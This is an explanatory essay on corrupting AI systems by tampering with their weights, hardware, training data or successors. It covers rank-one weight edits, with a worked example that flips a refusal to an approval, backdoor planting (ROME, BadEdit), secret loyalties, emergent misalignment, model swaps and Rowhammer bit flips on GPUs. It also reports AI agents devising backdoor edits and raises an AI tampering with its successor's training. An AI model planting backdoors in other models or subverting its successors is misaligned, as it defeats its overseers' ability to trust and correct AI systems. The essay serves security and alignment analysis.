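# Attacks That Bypass an AI's Judgment by Tampering with Its Weights, Hardware or Successors

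## What does it mean to corrupt an AI without persuading it?

Tampering attacks change what an AI system does by altering the system itself, rather than by giving it arguments or forged evidence. The attacker may edit the stored numbers that determine the AI's responses, disturb the chips it runs on, slip bad examples into the data it learns from, or corrupt the model that will replace it. Security researchers study these attacks mainly because companies and governments now give AI systems real work and permissions. The attacks also bear on the more speculative question of whether an AI could uphold fixed values for thousands or millions of years against people who want it to stop.

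### The lock-in claim

A value-enforcing AI is an AI, or an institution run by AIs, whose task is to uphold a fixed set of values over a long period. Nobody has built one. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest case that somebody could. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, they argue, people could store a detailed specification of their values without loss and build institutions of AIs that competently pursue those values until something outside stops them. If most of the world's economic and military powers backed such an institution, it could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. The values could be almost anything, such as a permanent ban on certain weapons or lasting reverence for one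 religion.

They claim that this is feasible, but say little about whether anyone would want to do it. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could manage that by stagnating completely. Trillions of years would require space travel and some luck with physics and alien civilisations. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, though they treat only a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust.

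*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a world power could fix a constitution forever. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, then give that AGI authority over the army and police, which by then would consist of machines. It would store copies of the AGI in several places. As the working AIs learned and changed over the years, it would reload the original to check whether they still held to their purpose. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever the US Supreme Court has a hard case.

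The argument depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the AIs are aligned, meaning here that they competently pursue the institution's goal and fail only by accident. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that a fairly easy version of alignment would be enough. The AIs need only be about as capable as people, with values close to the intended ones, and their makers could use slow and expensive methods because a dominant institution can forbid faster competitors. The second assumption is that the institution is dominant. It has no military or economic rival and can produce as many loyal AIs as it likes, enough to assign one to watch each person on Earth if necessary.

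They do acknowledge a possible weakness, in two sentences on cybersecurity. This is their main uncertainty about how an opponent might still do worldwide damage to such an institution, and they suggest that a centralised world might be vulnerable to hacks that a decentralised one would survive.

### The screening argument

There is a tempting reason not to worry about this. A value-enforcing AI might be far more intelligent than anyone who wanted to corrupt it, and it is hard to fool something much smarter than oneself. A comment in the forum thread *What does it mean for human values to be vulnerable to adversarial examples?* has the idea in passing. People who see no need for further moral development, the commenter worries, can "just tell their AI to block any outside messages" that might change their values. That AI guards its owners' values, but the same thought applies to an AI guarding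 its own. Written out, it runs:

1. Anyone who wants to change the AI's values has to influence the AI.
2. Influence arrives as inputs: messages, documents, evidence, sensor readings.
3. An AI much smarter than its manipulators sees through hostile inputs and rejects them.
4. So its values hold.

The filtering in step 3 is screening, in which an AI uses its own judgment to recognise and reject inputs meant to change its values or behavior. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not rely on screening. They assume only human-level AI, and they plan to deal with dangerous arguments partly by keeping the AIs from ever encountering them.

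Step 2 is false, so the argument fails even if we grant step 3, which is open to dispute, and assume that nobody ever fools this AI.

Let *x* be whatever the AI reads, and let *w* be its weights, the stored numbers, set by training, that determine how a neural network responds. The AI's output is *f*(*x*, *w*), where *f* is the computation the network performs. Part of that computation is screening, which judges *x* in a way that depends on *w*. An attacker who replaces *w* never submits an *x*, so screening has nothing to reject. Afterwards the AI screens its inputs with the new weights, however well it judged arguments with the old ones.

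Human values, like an AI's, can change without persuasion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list new information and new arguments as one entry among the ways that people's values change, but they also list starvation and ageing, which can change a person's priorities without any argument.

Step 2 looks natural partly because the standard theory of rational agents assumes it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the assumption with Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. Nothing in the game can directly alter his brain. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent, is Alexei's mathematical counterpart. At each step, AIXI sends an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to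 those that a shorter program can generate, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The environment can send AIXI any observation, but it cannot rewrite the rule by which AIXI chooses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI's policy as "fixed and not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment".

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to affect. No clean boundary with input and output channels separates her from that world. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, and other things in the world can modify those parts. Demski and Garrabrant are interested in the theory of agency, not security, but the contrast matters for security because AIXI is uncomputable and so can't be built. Any AI that somebody does build will be like Emmy,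 with parts that other things can modify, however intelligent it is.

A defender of the argument could broaden "input" to cover anything that physically affects the AI. That would make step 2 true but step 3 much harder to believe, because an AI does not read and judge the electrical charge in each of its memory cells as it does a document. A better reply is that a very intelligent AI would foresee tampering and guard its machinery in advance. Perhaps it would, but that is a claim about planning and physical security, and the defender would have to argue separately that a large lead in intelligence is enough to make it true.

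### Where the four routes enter

To see what there is to tamper with, it helps to follow a model from training to retirement.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. During training, an algorithm shows the network examples, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Developers do not write the resulting behavior as rules. If a model has learned to uphold a weapons ban, no line of code contains that ban, and a change to the weights that alters this behavior may not be recognizable as one.

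The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data, then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples to give it general knowledge. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller and more selective material, and often by rewarding responses that people prefer. Along the way they save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at particular moments. To use the model, they load a checkpoint onto chips and run it, which is called inference. During inference, the weights normally stay fixed while the inputs vary.

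A model in use usually receives updates, which are authorised changes to its weights, data or software and can include further fine-tuning. Eventually a successor replaces it. Developers often use the old model to make the new one, for instance through distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher".

Training, in the notation above, is a procedure that takes a set of data *D* and produces *w*. The four routes then enter at different points:

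| Route | When it enters | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | While a checkpoint sits in storage, or on its way to the chips | The attacker edits *w* or swaps in another file |
| Hardware | During training or inference | The chips compute something other than they should, even if the stored file is intact |
| Learning data | Pre-training, fine-tuning or a later update | Bad examples in *D* lead a correctly working training procedure to a bad *w* |
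| Successors | The making of the next model | The successor gets corrupted weights of its own, while the current AI's *w* never changes |

Attacks through training data are hard to classify. A training document is an input in one sense, since the network processes it. But ordinary training doesn't depend on whether the model agrees with the document. The algorithm computes an error and adjusts the weights, so a model can learn from a document it would have rejected in conversation. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classes such attacks as permanent because they change the model itself. The attacker needs to know what material the model is likely to learn from, but nothing about its internals. Unlike with a disturbed chip, an AI could use its judgment to screen the data beforehand and discard whatever looks hostile.

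The table also shows that, in MacAskill's scheme, reloading the original AGI to check on the others works only if the stored file is unaltered and the chips run it correctly. Copies, error correction and majority votes are meant to ensure this, but they protect best against faults that affect each copy independently.

### Sabotage and subversion

Tampering can break an AI or make it work well for somebody else. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting AI systems from secret modification, calls the first sabotage and the second subversion. Sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or wasteful of computing power. Ordinary performance tests tend to catch it.

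The crudest form of subversion is a systematic political bias, which evaluators can find by asking the model about politics often enough. A backdoor is harder to find because it is a planted behavior that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking on the battlefield, and then fails to engage. The most extreme form is a secret loyalty, a planted and undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. The most sophisticated secret loyalties need no trigger, and the model works out for itself how to help that actor in situations the attacker never foresaw. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), which describes the first test models built with narrow secret loyalties, places backdoors and secret loyalties on one spectrum, where a behavior triggered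 by a wider range of circumstances is closer to a loyalty.

Banerjee and Aarne say that the difference between a simple backdoor and a sophisticated secret loyalty lies mostly in how capable the model is, and that the attacker's method may be the same in both cases. Poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias might give a much stronger one the disposition to scheme. This is a forecast, not an experimental result. If it is right, an attacker gains more by subverting a smarter AI, so intelligence has the opposite of its effect in the screening argument.

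Sabotage makes a value-enforcing AI institution miss a plot or misapply a rule, until somebody notices the decline and a sound copy takes over. Random hardware faults will mostly look the same, since an arbitrary change is unlikely to favor anyone in particular. Subversion is worse because the institution stays competent. If subversion reaches the AIs that the others consult about what the values mean, the surveillance, backups and military dominance that made the original values hard to dislodge will serve and protect different values.

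### Who could get access

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers into seven types by what they can access. Three types can only give a model text to read: ordinary users, persistent users who refine each query based on the last response, and people who plant material on a web page or in an email for the model to find. Screening is an obstacle to all three. The other four can get around it by influencing training data, supplying fine-tuning data or updates, tampering with model files and software, or operating the system from inside.

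Outsiders are not confined to the first group. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers because they have money, undisclosed software flaws to exploit and agents to place. But some attacks need no break-in. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and later let users get around its safeguards. With this method, though, the attacker cannot control whether the planted text survives filtering or has the intended effect.

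Insiders can be more precise because they can reach the fine-tuning data, most of which is private, and study the filters that their poisoned examples have to pass. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives in particular, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. An outsider can also gain an insider's access. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers showed they could plant a backdoor by altering fewer than ten of a model's neurons, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) lists compromising an account, development pipeline or storage system as ways to get the necessary access. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

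An AI can also be corrupted through its developer's or user's suppliers. Developers buy training data and chips from other companies, and many organisations run models that somebody else trained. In guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that a freely downloadable model may pass through other parties and change before it reaches its user.

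Companies already use their models to write code and increasingly to do AI research, so a model with goals of its own could also have ample opportunity to tamper with its successor's training. It wouldn't need a human to devise the method. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Microsoft credits an AI coding agent with discovering most of the neuron-editing threat on its own.

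Over a long enough period, this last group may matter most. The dominance that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume would remove rival states, and an institution staffed by AIs would have no human employees to bribe or blackmail. Its insiders would be the AIs that train, repair and inspect one another. The case for trusting them depends on their alignment, which subversion changes.

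## How can a small change to an AI's weights change what it does?

An attacker who can write to a checkpoint still has to know what to change, because random changes mostly make the model worse. But researchers have rewritten single facts, planted behaviors that a trigger activates, and shifted a model's general character with changes that are tiny compared with the size of the file. Fairly simple algebra explains why this is possible.

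### Changing one response

A language model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and passes them through a series of layers. Much of a layer's work is multiplying an input vector *k* by a matrix *W*, a grid of numbers from the model's weights, to produce the vector *Wk*. Every input passes through the same grid, but a change to *W* can still alter the response to one input without spoiling the others.

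Suppose an attacker wants the layer to respond to *k* with a different vector, *v*. The simplest edit is:

*W′* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Here *k*ᵀ is *k* written as a row instead of a column, and *k*ᵀ*k* is a single number, the squared length of *k*. The expression in brackets is the difference between the output the attacker wants and the layer's current output. Multiplying a column by a row produces a grid in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Mathematicians call such a grid a rank-one matrix, so this change to the weights is a rank-one edit.

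To see what the edit does to any input *x*, multiply it through:

*W′x* = *Wx* + (*v* − *Wk*) × (*k*ᵀ*x*) / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

If *x* equals *k*, the fraction is 1 and the output is exactly *v*. If *x* is at right angles to *k*, then *k*ᵀ*x* is zero and the output doesn't change. For other inputs, the size of the change depends on how far *x* points along *k*.

Take a toy layer with two outputs, a score for "refuse" and a score for "approve", where the higher score wins. Let *k* represent a request that the layer currently refuses:

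```
W  = |  2    0  |      k = | 1 |      Wk  = | 2 |  refuse
     |  0    1  |          | 1 |            | 1 |  approve
```

The attacker wants the scores to be 1 and 2, so that "approve" wins. The gap *v* − *Wk* is (−1, 1), and *k*ᵀ*k* is 2. The formula gives:

```
W' = |  1.5  -0.5 |                   W'k = | 1 |  refuse
     |  0.5   1.5 |                         | 2 |  approve
```

The layer now approves the request. The input (1, −1), which is at right angles to *k*, still gets scores of 2 and −1. The input (1, 0) lies in between and gets half the change, so its scores go from 2 and 0 to 1.5 and 0.5, and the layer still refuses it. The edit changed all four numbers in the grid but only one of these three decisions.

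Two dimensions leave little room for avoiding side effects, but real models have far more dimensions. In Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese open-weight model used in several of the experiments below, the vectors passed between layers have 5,120 numbers. An edit keyed to one direction leaves 5,119 independent directions untouched, and two directions picked at random will be almost at right angles. But sentences about related things tend to produce similar vectors, so a practical edit has to account for the layer's other inputs.

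### From false facts to planted triggers

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used a refined version of this formula to change what language models state as fact. They called the method Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

The researchers first had to find where the model looks up a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the start of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and recorded its internal states as it completed the sentence correctly. Then they scrambled the subject's name so that the model failed, and restored the original states one at a time to see which ones brought back the correct answer. Over 1,000 statements, the states just before the answer mattered, as expected, but so did states in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name. The researchers concluded that those layers work as a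 memory that uses the subject as a key to retrieve its properties.

ROME writes a new pair into that memory. It takes the vector for the subject as *k* and searches for an output *v* that makes the model give the new answer. It then replaces *k*ᵀ with (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ in both places in the formula above. The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia, records which directions ordinary text tends to use, so the edit disturbs heavily used directions less. If text used all directions equally, ROME's formula would reduce to the simple one above.

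Meng and colleagues tested this on thousands of false statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model still favored the true answer 75% of the time, compared with 78% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also installed the false answers, but the model then favored the true answer for similar subjects only 40% of the time. In one example, they edited the model to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edited model then described a fictitious collaboration between Curie and the surgeon Joseph Lister, but the field it gave for another physicist did not change.

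ROME is also limited to changing one fact at a time, in one direction. A model can learn that the Space Needle is a landmark of some new city without learning that the city's landmark is the Space Needle. The method is not limited to one type of network. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to Mamba, a language model with a different internal design, on the grounds that any linear layer can act as this kind of memory.

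A backdoor is harder to write into a model's weights than a fact. Its trigger has to work in any sentence, but the same word produces different vectors in different sentences, so a single key is not enough. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) solved this by writing several key-value pairs for each backdoor, along with pairs from clean text that helped preserve normal behavior. The method needed 15 example sentences and about two minutes to alter GPT-2 XL. Conventional backdoor training on the same task used more than 67,000 examples and about two hours, and damaged the model's performance on unrelated tasks. In most tests, the edited models gave the attacker's chosen answer to nearly all inputs containing the trigger, and they performed almost normally on other inputs.

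Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the altered models on clean data, as a user who had downloaded one might. The backdoor still worked at least 99.9% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 85% to 89% of the time in the larger GPT-J. An institution that trained such a model further on clean data would probably not remove the backdoor.

Human experts had to design all of these edits. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (November 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the whole job. They gave DeepSeek Flash, a cheap commercial model, a description of the backdoor they wanted, some labelled reviews, and restricted tools for inspecting and changing another model's weights. They did not tell it where to edit or what formula to use, and it could not train the target model. The backdoor was harmless. The target had to label positive reviews as negative when one particular symbol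 appeared in one particular place, and ignore close variants of that symbol.

DeepSeek Flash succeeded in all 18 sessions, on three open models with between 0.8 and 3 billion weights. Liu and colleagues shut down the editor and tested the altered models separately. The trigger worked 99.2% of the time on the kind of review used for editing and 97.6% on another kind. A session cost $1.74 on average and took about 17 minutes. The first edited versions often reacted to the near-miss symbols as well, so the editor tested and revised its changes, usually through about four versions. One successful edit changed only 6,144 weights, or 0.0005% of the model.

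The target models had been public for some time, so the editor may have learned about their design during its own training. The targets were also small, and flipping a review's label is an easy task. Still, an AI agent also largely devised Microsoft's neuron edits, and both results suggest that an attacker may no longer need specialists in the internals of neural networks.

Banerjee and Aarne treat direct changes to weights as a lower priority than poisoned data because crude tampering is easy to spot. Setting many weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise sharply increases the model's error. Targeted edits have neither effect. Liu and colleagues' broader edits touched nearly every number in a matrix but changed the matrix by as little as 0.3% of its overall size, and average scores on general tests moved by less than two percentage points. Comparing the file with a trusted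 copy would expose such an edit, but routine performance tests probably would not.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning can also change behavior that researchers did not intend to change. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without any comment about the flaw. The model wrote bad code, as they expected, but it also recommended illegal acts, praised Nazi ideology and said that AIs should enslave humans when asked harmless questions unrelated to code. They call this emergent misalignment.

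The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original gave none. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models showed almost no effect. These rates depend heavily on the questions. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time on a broader set of 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

The effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code, or when they used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance to teach a class. They suspect that the model learns from the intent the answers seem to reveal, so training it to secretly give users flawed code teaches it to be the sort of assistant that would do that. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect without code, after training on bad advice about health, law,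 personal finance and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice.

An attacker with access to a checkpoint does not need the owner's training data, because they can fine-tune a copy elsewhere and write the resulting weights back. The change can also be very compact. Many developers fine-tune with a method called LoRA, which freezes the original matrix *W* and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter. The adapted layer computes (*W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*)*x*, where *r* is the adapter's rank and *α* sets its strength. If *r* is 1, *B* is a single column and *A* is a single row. The change is then a rank-one matrix, as in the toy example, but it is learned through training rather than calculated from a formula.

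Betley and colleagues report that later researchers produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, and in models with as few as half a billion weights. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the rank-1 result by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. For a square matrix of that model's width, a rank-1 adapter has 10,240 adjustable numbers, while the matrix has about 26 million. Rao and colleagues set the adapter's scaling factor, *α*, to 256, so the adapter could still have a large effect along its one direction.

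One direction can change so much most likely because the model already has the bad character in it. A network trained on human writing has to imitate both careful and reckless people, and fine-tuning may push it from one towards the other. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's internal states reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Across four unrelated subjects, the differences lay largely along the same few directions.

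Nadaf then added those directions to the untouched model's internal states as it ran. Adding them more strongly produced more misaligned answers, up to 45%, while adding a random direction of the same size had no such effect. Blocking the directions throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 28% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result in the larger Qwen3.5-27B, where moderate steering caused the most misalignment and stronger steering produced nonsense.

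If this account is right, the attacker's job is easier than the size of the change in behavior suggests, because pre-training has already built the character that the model takes on. The evidence for this mechanism has gaps and comes mostly from one family of models. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes, insecure code produced no more misaligned answers than the same code presented as teaching material, which is hard to reconcile with Betley and colleagues' controls.

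Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the shift in character as broad but uneven across questions. It tends to be stronger when a question resembles the training material, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that coding-related contexts brought it out in GPT-4o. An evaluator who asks ordinary questions could therefore miss much of it.

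Researchers disagree about how entrenched emergent misalignment is. Rao and colleagues trained a model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment and protect the model against the second round of bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model became vulnerable again. They conclude that emergent misalignment is brittle and depends on superficial features of the data. Nadaf, by contrast, tried three ways of editing it out of the weights afterwards, and all three failed.

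These findings are compatible, since further training may succeed where a direct edit does not. They offer little reassurance about a value-enforcing AI. If a modest amount of training can shift a model's character in either direction, the good character is no more stable than the bad one, and a repair helps only if someone notices that the model needs it.

### Replacing the whole checkpoint

An attacker who can overwrite the entire weights file doesn't need small edits. The attacker can train a corrupted model separately and replace the legitimate one with it, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap attack. Banerjee points out in a separate essay that this bypasses every defense based on data. Even if the owner vetted every training example perfectly, the model trained on them is no longer the one running.

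A swap requires access to the systems that store or load the model, but the attacker can spend months preparing the replacement, test it against the likely inspections and start again if it fails. The owner's main protection is to check that the file is the right one, using signed checkpoints and regular comparison with a reference copy.

With a swap, the attacker can install anything that somebody knows how to train. This is a problem for the lock-in argument. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that an institution's founders can reliably give an AI the values they choose, but the same method would presumably work for other values too. Better alignment techniques could therefore make a better substitute possible, provided that the attacker has those techniques and enough computing power. A dominant institution could keep both from outsiders, but it could hardly keep them from its own AIs.

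### Facts, habits and goals

No experiment described here gave a model a stable, long-term goal that it pursued competently. ROME changed stored facts. BadEdit and DeepSeek Flash mostly changed how models label or complete short pieces of text. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgments, but the method ties each edit to a phrase that describes one action, so the edit is more like changing a stored fact than changing a goal.

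Emergent misalignment affects far more of a model's behavior, but Betley and colleagues describe it as "diffuse, non-goal-directed". To work for a dictator, a model would have to do more than praise dictators in one answer out of five. It would have to recognise opportunities in unfamiliar situations, plan over many steps, hide its purpose when necessary and keep that purpose through later updates. None of these experiments tested for that combination. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models available at the time lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on an attacker's behalf, though they expected this to change soon.

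There is slight evidence that complicated behavior needs a larger change. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models in particular habits and tested whether the models could describe them. With insecure code, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer did as well as rank-32 adapters throughout the network. In a game where the model had to get another player to say a secret word, the small adapter did somewhat worse, scoring 56% against 68% for one of the words. The researchers attribute this to the game's greater complexity. However, the gap is modest, and they measured how well the models described the habit, not how well they played.

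A value-enforcing AI could be an easier target in one respect, because it would already have a stable goal and the competence to pursue it, and an attacker would only need to redirect them. Suppose an AI faithfully enforces a constitution, and an edit changes what it remembers about who may amend that constitution. The AI would keep its goal but use all its skill to enforce the wrong person's amendments. ROME's limits suggest this attack might fail because the rest of the AI's knowledge would contradict the edited fact, and a capable reasoner might notice. No published experiment has tried this on a system with such a goal.

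The attacker might not need the small edit to redirect the goal either. If one AI approves updates for the others, a backdoor that works on a single approval could let in a complete replacement checkpoint. The attacker could put the new goal into that checkpoint by ordinary training.

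## Can hardware faults change an AI while it runs?

An attacker can sometimes change an AI's weights without permission to write to them. While a model runs, its weights sit in memory chips as small electrical charges, and another program on the same machine may be able to disturb those charges. Researchers have ruined models this way with a single bit flip, which changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Making a model behave in a specific way takes much more knowledge, and several of the demonstrations are simulations. Faulty or malicious chips and software can also produce wrong results from intact weights.

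### How one program disturbs another's memory

Computers hold the data they are working on in memory called DRAM. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as an electric charge, and the cells are arranged in long, closely packed rows. The charge leaks, so the memory must refresh every row many times a second.

To read anything in a row, the memory has to activate the whole row, which slightly speeds up the leakage in neighboring rows. This is normally harmless, but if a program activates one row many thousands of times between refreshes, a weak cell in a neighboring row can change enough to read as the opposite value. Security researchers call this Rowhammer.

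An operating system stops programs from writing to each other's memory. Rowhammer gets around this because the attacking program only reads its own data, but does so rapidly enough that it can flip bits in nearby rows of memory belonging to another program. The operating system receives no write request to block, and a model stored in those rows receives no input to screen.

Researchers first described Rowhammer in 2014, in ordinary computer memory. Manufacturers responded with chips that track heavily used rows and refresh their neighbors early, but attackers learned to overload that tracking. Large AI models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics card. The attack caused eight flips in an Nvidia A6000, a popular workstation card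 that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker was an ordinary user whose program took turns with the victim's on the same card, and the card's error correction was off.

### Why one bit can matter so much

Many models store each weight in 16 bits. In a common format called FP16, one bit gives the sign, five bits give an exponent *e*, and ten bits give a fraction *m*. The weight is then:

± 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

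For a weight of 0.01, *e* is 8 and *m* is 287. In binary, 8 is 01000. The first of those five bits is worth 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 raises *e* from 8 to 24 and multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. The weight goes from 0.01 to about 655. Other flips in the same weight do far less:

| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent, fraction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01000 0100011111 | 0.010002 |
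| Sign | 1 01000 0100011111 | −0.010002 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11000 0100011111 | 655.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01000 0100011110 | 0.009995 |

Nearly all trained weights are smaller than 2, and every FP16 weight smaller than 2 has a 0 as its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit can make almost any weight far larger. Each of a layer's outputs is a sum over thousands of weights. If most of them are around 0.01 and one is 655, that one will usually outweigh all the others combined. The next layer then takes the bad output as input, and the error spreads.

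In the GPUHammer experiments, Lin and colleagues tried four of their bit flips on five image-recognition models. They made 50 attempts with each flip, moving the model in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the worst result. When the flip hit a top exponent bit, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, equivalent to guessing among 1,000 categories. Eight attempts were usually enough to produce a drop almost as large as the worst of the 50. When the flip hit a fraction bit instead, no attempt lowered ResNet50's accuracy by more than 0.02 percentage points.

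The effect of a bit flip also depends on the number format. Many language models use BF16, which has eight exponent bits instead of five. Flipping the top one multiplies a weight by 2^128, a 39-digit number, and may crash the program. Other models store weights as 8-bit integers, which can only range from −128 to 127. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, explain that this limit makes integer models sturdier, so attackers typically need more flips to get the effect they want.

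### Memory that repairs itself

The standard protection is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits alongside each block of data. Each check bit records whether a particular set of the data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. When the memory reads the block, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones.

If one bit has flipped, the pattern of failed checks identifies it, and the memory flips it back. Two flips produce a pattern that fits no single bit, so the memory can report an error but can't repair it. Three flips may produce the same pattern as a single flip elsewhere. The memory then flips that correct bit, leaving four bits wrong, and records a successful repair.

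ECC is off by default on the A6000, where it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised customers to switch it on. That was good advice at the time, because flips were so rare that two hardly ever fell in the same block.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to disturb the target rows much more intensely, which the team tested on four Nvidia workstation cards from the same generation. With ECC off, they got between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. On the A6000, they got 114,000 per gigabyte, compared with GPUHammer's 16. The flips included 387 pairs and two triples that each fell within a single 16-byte block, the amount of data the team believes each ECC code protects. These counts show the errors ECC would have had to handle if it had been on.

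The team could turn on ECC only for the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not offer the option. On the A6000 they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one triple bit flip that ECC repaired wrongly without raising an alarm. The detected errors shut the card down about once an hour. An attacker could still use them, because the card kept using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds before it stopped.

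Lin and colleagues aimed these flips at the page tables, not at an AI model. Page tables record where each program's data sits in memory, so a flip there can point a program at memory that belongs to someone else. With ECC on, they used this to take full control of the computer that housed the card, after about four days of preparation. With that control, an attacker needs no more flips to write whatever they like into the running model, including the kind of precise edit that ROME or BadEdit calculates.

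The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that Nvidia now advises customers to combine ECC with a feature that isolates the main computer's memory, to monitor error counts, and to restrict untrusted programs. But the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and the mechanism that retires bad rows reacts only to errors that ECC has detected. The GPUThor researchers would prefer stronger codes, or memory that counts how often each row is activated, but both require new hardware.

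### Which memory has held up

Some kinds of memory showed no flips. GPUThor's method produced none on a card with GDDR6X or a card with HBM2. It also produced none on several GDDR6 cards, although the four vulnerable cards use GDDR6 too. GPUHammer produced none on Nvidia's A100, which has HBM2e. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* describes another group's tests, in which most of the 25 GDDR6 cards were vulnerable but the cards with GDDR6X and GDDR7 were not.

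This is fairly good news for the largest models, which run on data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But it does not show that HBM is immune. Researchers with specialised test equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips, and newer HBM has built-in error correction that can hide single flips from testers. The A6000 also looked much safer in 2025 than in 2026, though its hardware had not changed. An institution meant to last for thousands of years could not treat a few years of failed attacks as proof that HBM is safe.

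### Random damage and chosen flips

The GPUHammer team flipped bits in random weights. In a language model with billions of weights, most random flips do little. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared random flips in Qwen and DeepSeek models with flips chosen by a search program. Average accuracy was 57% after the random flips and 5% after the flips chosen to produce harmful answers. One chosen flip led a model to tell a user that humans should be exterminated.

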